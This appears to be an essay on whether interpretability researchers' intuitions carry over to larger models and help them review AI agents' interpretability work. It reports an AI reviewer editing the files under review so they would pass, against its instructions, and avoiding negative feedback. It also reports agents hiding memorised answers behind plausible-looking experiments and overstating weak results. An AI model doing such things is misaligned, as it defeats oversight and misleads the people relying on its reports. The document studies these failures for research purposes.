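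In one of the positions, the grandmaster developed a bishop straight to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first placed the bishop on g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. The detour prepares for a variation several moves later in which White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is better after this sacrifice if Black's pawn is on h6, because Black's king is exposed, but is losing otherwise.

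Strong players know about provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, so AlphaZero built this plan from familiar parts. The grandmaster still found none of the four moves for this concept before studying AlphaZero's calculations, and two of four afterwards. This is a problem for the reply to the selection objection, because even if strong systems do combine familiar parts, experts may not recognise the combination.

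Some concepts were harder to teach. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes one that involves gaining space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one position before the teaching, but rejected its move in a later position because the opponent could try to hold on to the extra material. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero and people differ partly in when they treat a concept as relevant. AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of the pieces and the safety of its king than human principles recommend, and more to space and active pieces. Someone who found features for all of these in its network could still misjudge which would determine its move.

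The researchers could not fully describe the concepts either. They linked the bishop concept to known ones, including space and recapturing pieces, but acknowledged that what its examples have in common may not be obvious. The grandmaster improved without a name for it. People can therefore learn to use some unfamiliar concepts from examples before anyone can put them into words. This is hopeful for reviewers, but their usual task is different, because they have to decide whether a written label is right.

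### How far the chess result reaches

Schut and colleagues show that a superhuman system can have concepts that are largely absent from human play, and that people can probably learn some of them. They cannot show what share people could learn, because they selected concepts for teachability before any person saw them. The 97.6% of candidates they removed does not estimate the unteachable share either, because some of those candidates were already known or applied to only one position, and they tested teachability on another version of AlphaZero instead of a person. The search could also find only concepts that correspond to a single direction, so it would have missed concepts with a more complicated form.

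The four pupils were also exceptional, as they were among the best chess players in the world. Most interpretability researchers are nowhere near that level in the subjects where a model might surpass people. Knowing how to train a dictionary or patch an activation would not have helped anyone see why the bishop belonged on g5.

Chess also makes it unusually easy to check whether a strange idea is good, because a player can work through the replies and every game ends in an undisputed result. One grandmaster described part of AlphaZero's plan in another position as "not natural", but could then follow the moves to see why it worked. If an interpretability agent attributed an equally unnatural concept to a model that reasons about medicine or economics, a reviewer might have no such way to check it. The grandmasters initially missed AlphaZero's move in 39 of 52 positions. The researchers had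 chosen difficult positions, but the misses still show that even experts' intuitions can lead them away from the correct answer when a system is stronger than they are.

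## When a researcher's intuition deserves trust

Chess masters are a classic example of experts with reliable intuition. They practise for thousands of hours, the rules never change, and they soon find out whether a move was bad. Premise 4, that researchers' intuitions track real regularities in models, assumes that interpretability researchers have learned under similar conditions.

### Two conditions for reliable intuition

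In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein examined when professionals can trust their intuition. They had expected to disagree, because Klein had spent his career studying successful experts such as fire commanders, while Kahneman had mostly studied errors of judgement. But they agreed that intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back a stored pattern and the pattern suggests an answer.

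Intuition can be trusted only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the expert needs long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Experts who forecast political events years ahead do not meet the first condition, and they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but develops only under specifiable conditions.

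Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions came true. He presumably felt very sure of himself, since confidence depends largely on how consistent the evidence is, and weak, redundant evidence can be very consistent.

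### What researchers find out, and how soon

The earlier comparisons suggest that the first condition partly holds. The steps of the IOI circuit are fairly regular within the Pythia family, but an SAE's entries change with the dictionary size and even the random seed.

The feedback a researcher gets depends on what she is judging. If she predicts that ablating a head will halve the margin between two names, she can run the experiment and know within minutes, but she may never find out for certain whether she is right that the head copies names. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, point out that there is no ground truth for the concepts a language model uses, so nobody can check directly whether an SAE has found them.

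Kahneman and Klein call it "fractionated expertise" when professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Interpretability researchers are probably similar. They can become good at predicting the effects of interventions without becoming equally good at judging explanations, and success at the first may make them overconfident about the second.

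Feedback on an explanation often comes in a later paper, which other researchers may dispute. In November 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that activation patching can produce an illusion when it changes only a chosen subspace of the activations. In January 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its method. A researcher who had relied on subspace patching would have learned that experts disagreed about it, but not whether her own results were wrong.

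Some of the field's habits also resemble the physician's. If a researcher labels a feature from the examples that activate it most strongly, then checks the label against more such examples from the same dataset, the label will usually fit. Each successful check makes her more confident in both the label and the procedure, even if the label would fail on other text.

### Why intuitions about methods might transfer better

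A researcher might expect name-copying heads to come late in a network, or expect a model to represent a broad concept such as harmful intent as a combination of a few simpler ones. These intuitions about mechanisms concern what training has produced, and either could be wrong for a larger model.

Two intuitions about methods are that a score means little until one has compared it with a random baseline, and that a head may matter even if ablating it does nothing. The case for the baseline doesn't depend on the model's mechanism. Suppose a feature's label gets a high score on some test. How far this supports the claim that the feature reflects something the model learned depends on the ratio

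$$\frac{P(\text{high score}\mid\text{learned})}{P(\text{high score}\mid\text{not learned})}$$

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so testing one gives an estimate of how often features get high scores without learning. If its features get high scores as often as a trained model's do, a high score is no evidence of learning. This reasoning applies to networks of any depth and to mechanisms that nobody has thought of.

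The reasoning applies to any model, but researchers may still fail to use it. In an early study of expert intuition, which Kahneman and Klein describe, statisticians and methodologists chose sample sizes for realistic experiments. Two of them had written statistics textbooks. When the participants followed their intuition, they chose poorly because they did not apply rules they certainly knew. The researchers who ran the study recommended calculating the sample size instead.

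### Three intuitions that failed

The label illusion in BERT came from the intuition that a neuron's strongest examples reveal what it represents. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of text, two of them from Wikipedia. This is partly because each collection covers a narrow, separate region of BERT's activation space. Nearby sentences in this space tend to be about similar things, so the ten strongest examples from one region will usually share a theme whichever direction the researcher looks along, and are redundant rather than additional evidence. BERT did have some directions with a stable meaning. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, in which the word became more or less common as the neuron's activation rose, but only 1.9% did so in all four. The researchers exposed the error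 by running the same model on different text, without needing a larger one.

In the second case, researchers expected that an SAE with accurately labelled features must have found something the model had learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with randomised weights. They had a language model label 100 features from each SAE, then tested how well the labels predicted where the features were active. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Many features of the random networks seem to have responded to a single word, which is easy to label because even a random network receives the identity of every token. One such feature fired on "papers",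 and its label mentioned written documents even though one of its top three examples was about abrasive papers.

Model size mattered here, though less than it first appears. Heap and colleagues note that in 2023 the same kind of check clearly separated trained from random one-layer networks, and that in their own tests random networks scored relatively low at 70 million parameters, with the gap narrowing in larger models. Yet they describe the detailed curves for the 70-million-parameter model as similar, and say that the scores already fail to distinguish trained from random networks at 410 million. Someone who had run the check only on a one-layer model would have wrongly concluded that it reliably separates the two, but a model of ordinary research size was enough to correct that mistake. The SAEs had 64 entries for every dimension of the activations, so the dictionaries grew with the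 models. Heap and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries have more specific features that are easier to label, which could explain why scores rose with model size in both trained and random networks.

The third intuition was that SAE features would improve probes, which are classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. If features correspond to the model's own concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should ignore accidental patterns in its training data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a newspaper headline had appeared on the front page. For each task they picked whichever method did best on validation data, first from a set of standard methods and then from the same set with SAE probes added. They picked an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on new data. Adding them also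 gave no overall advantage when examples were few or classes were unbalanced. On mislabelled data, an SAE probe did no better than ordinary logistic regression.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result on a safety task. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, then tested them on new datasets with new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). A simple linear probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. Probes that used several SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar data but did worse on the new data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. SAEs did help the researchers notice that only the harmless training examples contained questions, a difference any probe could have used. The team removed this and other accidental differences before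 the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

In both studies, researchers found the error by adding a strong baseline on the same model. They could also have run the comparison on smaller models, though the result might have been different. The correction still took time. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had listed scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals in an earlier update. Kantamneni and Engels write in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results for SAEs had "initially tricked" them, and that the improvements disappeared each time they looked hard for a better baseline.

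All three failures involved intuitions about methods, so experience with small models does not guarantee that those intuitions are right. The probing case also shows that the two kinds of intuition can depend on each other. Smith and colleagues expected SAE probes to generalise well because they assumed harmful intent was a simple combination of a few basic concepts. In hindsight, they say they are not sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task. The habit of checking a result against other data or a simpler alternative proved reliable in each case.

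We also can't infer from these cases how often a larger model is needed to expose an error. Researchers could report only the mistakes they had caught in models they were able to study. Any mistakes that become visible only in much larger models would not be on the list yet.

### How a method can fail at scale

Researchers should still compare against random baselines when they move to larger models, but they have to recompute the baseline for each model rather than rely on values they remember from smaller ones. Someone who learned from one-layer transformers that random networks get low label scores would be wrong to expect the same of a random Pythia-6.9B. The chance level of CKA also rises with model width.

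The researcher also has to decide what to randomise. Heap and colleagues tested several randomised versions of Pythia, including one with its weights from before training and one with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The second resembled the trained model more closely on the standard measures, so it was the harder test to pass. They did find a way to separate trained from random networks, by measuring how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. This spread increased in the later layers of trained models but stayed low in random networks. To choose that measure, someone had to suspect that the random networks' features were responding to single words.

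Ablation depends more on the mechanism. A researcher who knows about the backup heads in GPT-2 small should be cautious about any ablation that has no effect, but she still won't know which other heads to remove at the same time. An automated search could test all 10,296 pairs of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. A model with 10,000 heads would have about 50 million pairs, and the backup might involve more than two heads. She would have to guess where to look, based on what she knows about mechanisms in smaller models.

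Kahneman and Klein give the example of experienced firefighters, who can often sense when a building is about to collapse but had no chance to learn how a skyscraper behaves when its heat shielding has unexpected damage. The cues may even reverse, as some of the signs that nurses used to detect infection in infants were the opposite of those in adults. Similarly, copy suppression heads hurt performance on the IOI task in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia.

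An experienced reviewer might at least notice that a large model is behaving strangely. Kahneman and Klein count recognising an unfamiliar situation as a mark of real expertise. This hope is more reasonable when something visibly breaks than when a method keeps producing clean results that no longer mean what they used to. The labels from the random networks gave no sign of a problem, because they scored about as well as those from trained models.

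### Testing intuition with predictions made in advance

The most direct test of premise 4 would be to ask researchers to predict results before anyone runs the experiments. Smith and colleagues' account of their expectations is weaker evidence, because they reported them afterwards and gave no probabilities. Other researchers have described similar surprises, such as finding that ablating GPT-2 small's name movers had little effect and that networks did not favour simple representations in group composition. These reports show that expert expectations can be wrong, but they are poor evidence of how often, because researchers are more likely to mention a surprise than a result they expected.

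A proper test could give researchers a description of an experiment on a model they had not studied, and ask for the probability of a particular result, such as a head's ablation cutting performance by at least half. With $n$ predictions, where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the result occurred and 0 otherwise, the average squared error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

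Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and lower scores are better. The experts' scores should be compared with those of people who know machine learning but have not done interpretability research, and with the score of a simple rule that predicts the same result as in the nearest smaller model. The rule could be hard to beat. Kahneman and Klein report that simple formulas tend to outperform professionals when the available cues are weak, largely because formulas use those cues consistently.

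If experts beat both comparison groups on small models but not on larger ones, their intuition would be real but limited to small models. If they kept their advantage on larger models, that would support premise 4 much better than any argument from the recurrence of circuits. The test should score predictions about interventions separately from predictions about whether an explanation will hold up on new data, because researchers get quick feedback on the first kind but rarely on the second.

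## How well people can judge interpretability work done by AI

Premise 5 is that researchers' intuitions help them judge AI-produced work better than they could with explicit tests alone. For this to be true, people must at least catch errors in such work. Several studies from 2026 make it possible to compare AI agents' conclusions about a model with people's judgments of those conclusions. None of these studies was designed to test the premise, so most of the evidence comes from individual errors and how someone found them.

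### What an interpretability agent does

Haklay and colleagues' agent starts from a circuit that other researchers have already found. It receives 20 example sentences and one component to explain at a time. It can patch activations, see where a head attends, number the tokens in a sentence, and apply the logit lens, which runs an intermediate activation through the model's output step to show which words that activation makes more likely.

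The agent begins with attention and logit-lens results for ten sentences. It interprets them, writes several hypotheses, and requests experiments to tell the hypotheses apart, giving a reason for each experiment. It repeats this with the new results until it writes a final explanation. This took an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then groups the components by the functions described in the final explanations.

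In one run, the agent studied head 9.9 of GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), a name mover in the IOI circuit. In the three sentences the agent cited, the head put 81% to 87% of its attention on the right name. The agent considered whether the head finds the recipient after verbs of giving, finds whoever is not acting regardless of the verb, or looks at a certain position. It then wrote sentences with "talked to" and "looked at", swapped the order of the names, and added a third person. It concluded that the head attends to the person who is not acting and makes that person's name more likely as the next word.

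Much of this is right, but a reader who knows the circuit would object to two claims. The agent says the head identifies the recipient, but much of that identification comes from the S-inhibition heads, which direct the name movers away from the repeated name. The agent also claims that the head carries structural information rather than the identity of a name, because patching it did not transfer specific names. But the agent's logit-lens results show that the head's output predicts the attended name with a probability close to 1. The other name movers, which the agent did not patch, could have masked the patch's effect.

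One of the experiments also seems to contain a mistake. The agent asked for the attention from position 10 in three sentences at once. If each word and full stop is one token, one of these sentences has 11 tokens and another has 10, so position 10 cannot be the last word of both. The tool can return the attention from the wrong word without an error message. The mistake may not have changed the conclusion here, but a reader who saw only the final explanation could not have known about it.

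### Agreement with published explanations

Haklay and colleagues compared the agent's explanations with six published circuit analyses. Two covered the IOI task, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The others covered completing a range of years, predicting the last letter of an acronym, naming the colour of an object, and tracking which object is in which box. The box-tracking analysis used LLaMA-7B and had the largest circuit, with 64 heads. For each explanation, GPT-5 chose the published description that fitted it best. The explanation counted as correct if that description belonged to the component the agent was explaining.

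By this measure, the agent looked competitive with human experts, although it usually fell short of a perfect match. A simpler system did about as well. It received a fixed batch of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one pass, without forming hypotheses or choosing experiments.

The scoring method may be partly responsible. For the task about years, GPT-5 had only two descriptions to choose from, one for all the MLPs in the circuit and one for all the attention heads. A vague explanation can still be closer to one of these than to the other. The score also doesn't depend on how the agent reached its explanation, so the agent gets no credit for testing its hypotheses on new sentences.

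A more serious problem is that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised the IOI circuit. When the researchers asked about the circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads by number with their functions. It correctly named all three main name movers and all four S-inhibition heads, but wrongly added two heads to the duplicate-token group. GPT-5 also recalled parts of the circuit, but less accurately. It named two S-inhibition heads, one incorrectly.

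The agent never mentioned that it recognised the task, most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, and it did not reproduce the published findings perfectly. To a reviewer reading the record of its experiments, the work would have looked like an honest investigation. The researchers discovered the problem by asking the model directly.

Agents can also guess the answer. Claude Opus 4.1 did not recognise the box-tracking circuit, but it described roughly the right algorithm: link each object to its box, carry that link forward, look up the box in the question, and copy the object. Such a simple task has few plausible solutions, so a sensible guess will often resemble the published answer.

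Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided memorised answers by using 84 small transformers with circuits known by design, but still found agents guessing. On 31 of the tasks, they compared their own agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent that used the same underlying model but was free to choose its methods. Claude Code ran a causal experiment in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it inferred the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the transformer. Claude Code did worse on individual components, but both agents described the overall task correctly 77% of the time, so an agent can correctly describe what a network computes without having looked inside it.

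### Testing for memory by adding noise

To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of its IOI experiments. They shuffled the values in each result and gave the agent a mixture of the true and shuffled versions:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the agent sees the true result, and at $\alpha = 1$ it sees only the shuffled one. Accuracy fell sharply for both the agent and the one-pass system once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7. Memory alone therefore cannot account for their performance, because a system reciting the published circuit should stay accurate even at high noise.

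Accuracy hardly changed below that level, which is harder to interpret. Suppose a head puts 0.87 of its attention on the right name. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the name keeps about 0.26, while the shuffled version puts about 0.61 on some other word, which now stands out more in any one sentence. But if the shuffling differs between sentences, that word changes each time while the right name keeps its 0.26. An agent could then recover the true pattern by comparing several sentences, without remembering anything. An agent that half remembered the circuit could also use the weakened evidence to confirm what it already believed. Haklay and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not distinguish these explanations.

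Mislabelling the evidence might better show whether the agent is analysing it or recalling known results. Researchers could give the agent results from an induction head and tell it that they came from head 9.9. If it still described a name mover, it would be relying on what it remembers about head 9.9.

### When the published label is the problem

In some cases where the agent disagreed with the experts, the evidence favoured the agent. Tigges and colleagues had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent did not consistently find that pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

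The label may still be fair for the IOI task, because the new examples were not IOI sentences and the head may behave more regularly on IOI sentences. The 42% figure is also much higher than one would expect from a head with no preference for the previous token. But the name suggests a general function, and someone who relied on it would be wrong about this head more than half the time.

The box-tracking circuit had a similar problem on a larger scale. Its discoverers labelled 40 heads as value fetchers, which are supposed to find the correct object and copy it to the end of the sentence. Haklay and colleagues tested each head on 500 examples. Only 12 of the 40 heads attended most strongly to the correct object in more than half of the examples. For five heads, the logit lens gave an incorrect object from the sentence as the top prediction more than half the time. The group as a whole may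 still fetch the right object, but the label is a poor description of many of the individual heads.

In cases like these, knowing the literature can make a reviewer worse at judging the agent's work. A reviewer who remembered the published label would be inclined to mark the agent wrong. The agent's results prompted a second look, and a simple measurement on more text then showed how limited the label was.

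### Comparing heads by swapping them

Haklay and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no expert labels, because such labels can be wrong and agents can memorise them. They reasoned that swapping the weights of two heads that do the same job should make little difference to the model, a property they call swap-invariance.

The researchers gave one head the other's key and query weights (KQ) and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed, then did the same with the value and output weights (OV), which determine what a head writes. The distance between two heads is the average of the two effects:

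$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the probabilities do not change and grows as they diverge.

These distances make it possible to score any grouping of heads. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its group, and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

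$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means the head clearly belongs with its group, a score near 0 means it could equally belong to the next group, and a negative score means it is closer to that other group. The table shows average scores for each circuit. The agent's best-run column shows the highest score among 15 groupings.

| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
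|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups beat random ones on every circuit, so their judgement at least partly reflected how the heads behave. They also beat the agent's average on every circuit, though only narrowly on two. The agent's best run beat the experts on three circuits, but this comparison favours the agent because it had 15 attempts.

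Even the experts' scores are low, at most 0.21. The experts may have grouped heads that do rather different things. The swap may also understate how similar two heads are, because heads in different layers receive differently encoded input, so two heads could do the same job but each work only in its own layer. The measure can also overstate similarity when two heads barely affect the output, since swapping them changes little whatever they do.

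Swap-invariance also evaluates only the grouping. An agent could group all the name movers together, describe them as heads that detect verbs, and still get a good score, so someone would have to check the description separately. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept, and it did not always agree with the experts. Groupings with better silhouette scores tended to match the experts' groups on the IOI task in GPT-2 small (a rank correlation of 0.74), but the two were almost unrelated in Pythia-160M (0.03).

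### Weak tests and misread numbers

Memorisation and flawed labels make it difficult to tell whether an agent's conclusion is right, but other errors are visible in its experiments. Khan and colleagues had people grade the steps of their agent's investigations on 17 components from 0 to 2. With GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the underlying model, the agent's hypotheses nearly always fitted its observations, with an average score of 1.94. Its plans for testing them scored lower, from 1.24 with Sonnet to 1.71 with GPT-5.4. However, only 52% of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% of Sonnet's.

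In one network that flags spam words, an MLP detects whether each word is on a list of spam keywords. The agent instead proposed that the MLP detects spam by combining information from earlier tokens. It tested this by patching the MLP at the spam words and ablating one neuron, which could show that the MLP matters for detecting spam but not whether it uses earlier tokens. A reviewer who knows that MLPs process each position separately would at least ask which attention head had brought over the information from earlier tokens.

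Khan and colleagues also tried their agent on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a natural model. People judged the agent's descriptions of ten components.

| Underlying model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini gave the best descriptions of the small transformers but by far the worst of the Llama circuit. Some components of that circuit look important under the logit lens but have little causal effect, and Gemini often treated the logit lens results as evidence of a causal role. Ten components in one circuit are too few to rank the agents reliably. Still, a reviewer who used the small transformers to decide which agent to trust would have trusted the wrong one on this larger, naturally trained model.

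Agents also misread results they already had. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, an agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text, and must choose the best SAE feature for it from the 131,072 at one layer of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The agent writes its own test passages and checks how strongly different features respond. The researchers ran ten agents on 20 such tasks, three times each.

Some agents used the evidence well. While looking for a feature for cats, Claude Opus 5 found one that responded with a strength of 32.9 to a sentence about a cat. The feature also scored 44.0 on "Copycat killer" and 24.5 on "Catalytic converter". The agent identified it as a detector for the letters "cat" and rejected it.

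On the Portuguese task, however, Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature that had responded more strongly to the English control sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese original (3.81). GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature that responds to descriptions of clinical symptoms. It submitted one that scored 70.25 on a patient history that described no symptoms, and dismissed that response as negligible in its report. A reviewer with no interpretability experience could catch the Portuguese error by comparing the two numbers.

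### How far the agents fall short of an expert reference

*SAEScientist-Bench* also compares the agents' choices with reference features. The best agent overall, Kimi K3, scored 65.8, compared with 85.6 for the reference. The agents came close to the reference on selectivity, which measures how well a feature separates texts about the concept from other texts. The best agent scored 92.9 and the reference 98.9. On steering, which measures how strongly the feature brings the concept into the model's output, the best agent scored 31.5 and the reference 57.8.

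The reference that the researchers call "Expert" is a set of features that they took from a public steering preset or selected themselves. No human expert did the task under the agents' conditions, so these figures do not show how agents compare with people. For most concepts, the researchers also checked the reference features on the same texts that they later used to score the agents, which favours the reference on selectivity.

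The steering comparison also has problems. The researchers used five prompts to tune the steering strength for each feature that an agent chose, but kept fixed strengths for the reference features. GPT-4o then rated how much the concept appeared in the output, with no penalty for broken text. On the task about property listings, two features that agents chose scored 90 and 94 for steering, well above the reference score of 39, but produced broken text in 33% and 53% of outputs. The overall gap in steering is large, but it is unclear how much of it reflects poor choices by the agents.

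The remaining part of the overall score depends on how highly a feature ranks among all the features active on the target texts. If $r$ is its average rank and $r_{\text{ref}}$ the reference feature's, the score is

$$\text{Rank} = 100\times\frac{2\,r_{\text{ref}}}{r+r_{\text{ref}}}$$

For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the reference feature. The chosen feature's average rank was 643, in the top 0.5% of the dictionary, but the reference feature's was 13, so the choice scored only 4 out of 100 on rank. It was a good choice for detecting or producing Portuguese, but probably a poor one for finding the model's main representation of Portuguese. A reviewer has to decide which of these purposes matters, and could miss this by looking only at the average score.

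### Human and AI reviewers on the same work

The most direct evidence about reviewers comes from *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), which collected 30 research projects in mechanistic interpretability. In ten of them, an AI agent replicated a published result. In another ten, an AI agent investigated an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories by human researchers.

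Bai and colleagues' AI reviewer, MechEvalAgent, runs on Claude Code. It compares each project's plan, code and conclusions, then reruns the code. A fresh session tries to reproduce the results without seeing the original report, and another part of the system tests whether the findings hold on a different model or new examples. The reviewer answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the conclusions match the recorded results. Bai and colleagues ran it three times and counted a failure if any run reported one.

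Three people, all authors of the paper, used the same checklist and also tried to reproduce the work. Only one of them reviewed each project. They found 87 failures. The AI reviewer caught 67 of these and reported 51 more that the people had missed. It agreed with the people on more than 80% of the checklist judgements. The people took 2.2 hours per project on average, while the AI reviewer usually needed less than 30 minutes for the agents' projects and about an hour for those done by humans.

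The 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most judgements were passes. The AI reviewer marked roughly a quarter of the items as failures. If its 118 reported failures and the people's 87 come from the same set of items, the people failed about one item in six, and a reviewer that passed everything would have agreed with them more than 80% of the time. The AI reviewer caught 77% of the failures that people identified, which is a better measure of its usefulness.

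The 51 additional failures are also less certain than the 67 shared ones. The same authors gave the AI reviewer's assessments an average rating above 4.7 out of 5, but they had designed the system and rated only one of its three runs. Some of the additional failures reflect different readings of the checklist. For example, the AI reviewer objected when an agent copied a block of code to run it on new inputs, while the people usually did not. Independent reviewers might accept fewer of the 51.

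Bai and colleagues also tested AI reviewers that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. Their agreement with people fell to about 45% on average. They reported too many failures, so being persuaded by the report does not fully explain their errors. They also had to judge some things they could not check, such as whether the code ran without errors. The result shows that an AI reviewer needs to run the code to give calibrated answers to this checklist. The study did not test how well a person would do with the report alone.

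In early trials by Bai and colleagues, the AI reviewer sometimes edited the files it was reviewing so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers restricted its access to the files and used version control to detect changes. They also noticed that it tended to avoid giving negative feedback when the checklist was ambiguous.

### Which errors took experience to find

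Knowledge of the field helped most when a result was accurate but did not support the claim. MechEvalAgent sometimes accepted that a finding held for another model because the early layers seemed to have a similar function, but the human reviewers thought this test was too weak. A similar objection applies to crediting head 9.9 with what the S-inhibition heads do. In both cases, rerunning the experiments would reproduce the agent's numbers.

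Running the code exposed a different set of errors. In a project on acronyms, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit's outputs and the full model's, but the AI reviewer got 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples and didn't say so. The human reviewer found nothing wrong with the project. Finding some other errors only required opening the files. In one human-written repository, the code for two experiments in the paper was missing, and in another, a notebook was too badly formatted to open.

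Many mistakes could be caught just by comparing a claim with a number. In an IOI replication, the agent concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although the circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's performance. In a project on unanswerable questions, ablating the supposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components. The human reviewer objected in general terms that the conclusions lacked justification, while the AI reviewer cited the specific numbers. People sometimes caught such errors when the AI reviewer missed them. One noticed that an agent's figure of +0.13 for a neuron came from a single translation task instead of the average over the full task.

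Human reviewers also raised false alarms. One criticised an agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without a reason, but the code showed that the agent switched only after the first model failed to load.

Even an experienced researcher who reran the code would not have discovered that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised the IOI circuit, because the experiments were real and the explanations plausible. Discovering this required asking the model a separate question. Similarly, checking version control was a safer way to detect the AI reviewer's edits than reading its conclusions.

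Some failures presumably escaped everyone. If people and the AI reviewer found failures independently, and all the reported failures were real, a standard estimate of the number that both missed is

$$\frac{20\times 51}{67}\approx 15$$

where 20 is the number that only people found, 51 the number that only the AI reviewer found, and 67 the number that both found. The estimate would be too low if the same failures are hard for both to see, which seems likely. It would be too high if many of the 51 were false alarms. In any case, it covers only failures that the checklist asks about.

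These examples cannot show what share of errors takes experience to catch, because the researchers chose which errors to describe. The studies also did not compare experienced interpretability researchers with other competent programmers. Bai and colleagues' human reviewers had both expertise and hours to examine the code, so either could explain why they found 20 additional failures.

None of this work tests how well people judge explanations of a frontier model. The agents explained small purpose-built transformers, GPT-2 and Pythia models, LLaMA-7B, Llama-3-8B and the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, all of which are small or old by current standards. Reviewers could check many of the results against published circuits and could afford to rerun experiments. The agents were also far more capable than the models they explained. When an agent investigates a model as capable as itself, reviewers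 will usually have no published answer to compare with, and rerunning the experiments may be too expensive.

A fairer test of experience would give the same reports written by AI agents to interpretability researchers and to machine-learning engineers who have never worked in the field, with equal time and access to the code. The reports should cover a model that neither group has studied and contain errors known to the organisers. If the researchers found more of the errors without raising more false alarms, the difference would measure what their experience adds.

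## Tests that do not depend on the reviewer's intuition

If explicit tests are enough to judge AI-produced work, premise 5 is false, and it matters much less whether researchers' intuitions transfer to larger models. Swap-invariance and MechEvalAgent each automate part of a reviewer's job, and it may be possible to automate more of it.

### Automating the research against a score

The case for explicit tests is strongest if nobody has to judge explanations at all, only what they make possible. Suppose an AI agent invents interpretability methods. Each method $I$ processes the target model once and stores the result, much as researchers train an SAE once and reuse it. A second agent then solves tasks about the model's behaviour, both with and without the stored result. It might have to predict which training example would improve the model most, or whether a jailbreak that works on one request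 will work on others. Such questions are expensive to answer from behaviour alone, but brute force can check the answers. The inventing agent never sees the tasks that determine its reward:

$$R(I) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[R_t\left(P_t^{\text{with}} - P_t^{\text{without}},\ C_t^{\text{without}} - C_t^{\text{with}}\right)\right]$$

Here $P_t$ is the second agent's performance on task $t$, $C_t$ is the compute it used, and $R_t$ converts the two gains into a score.

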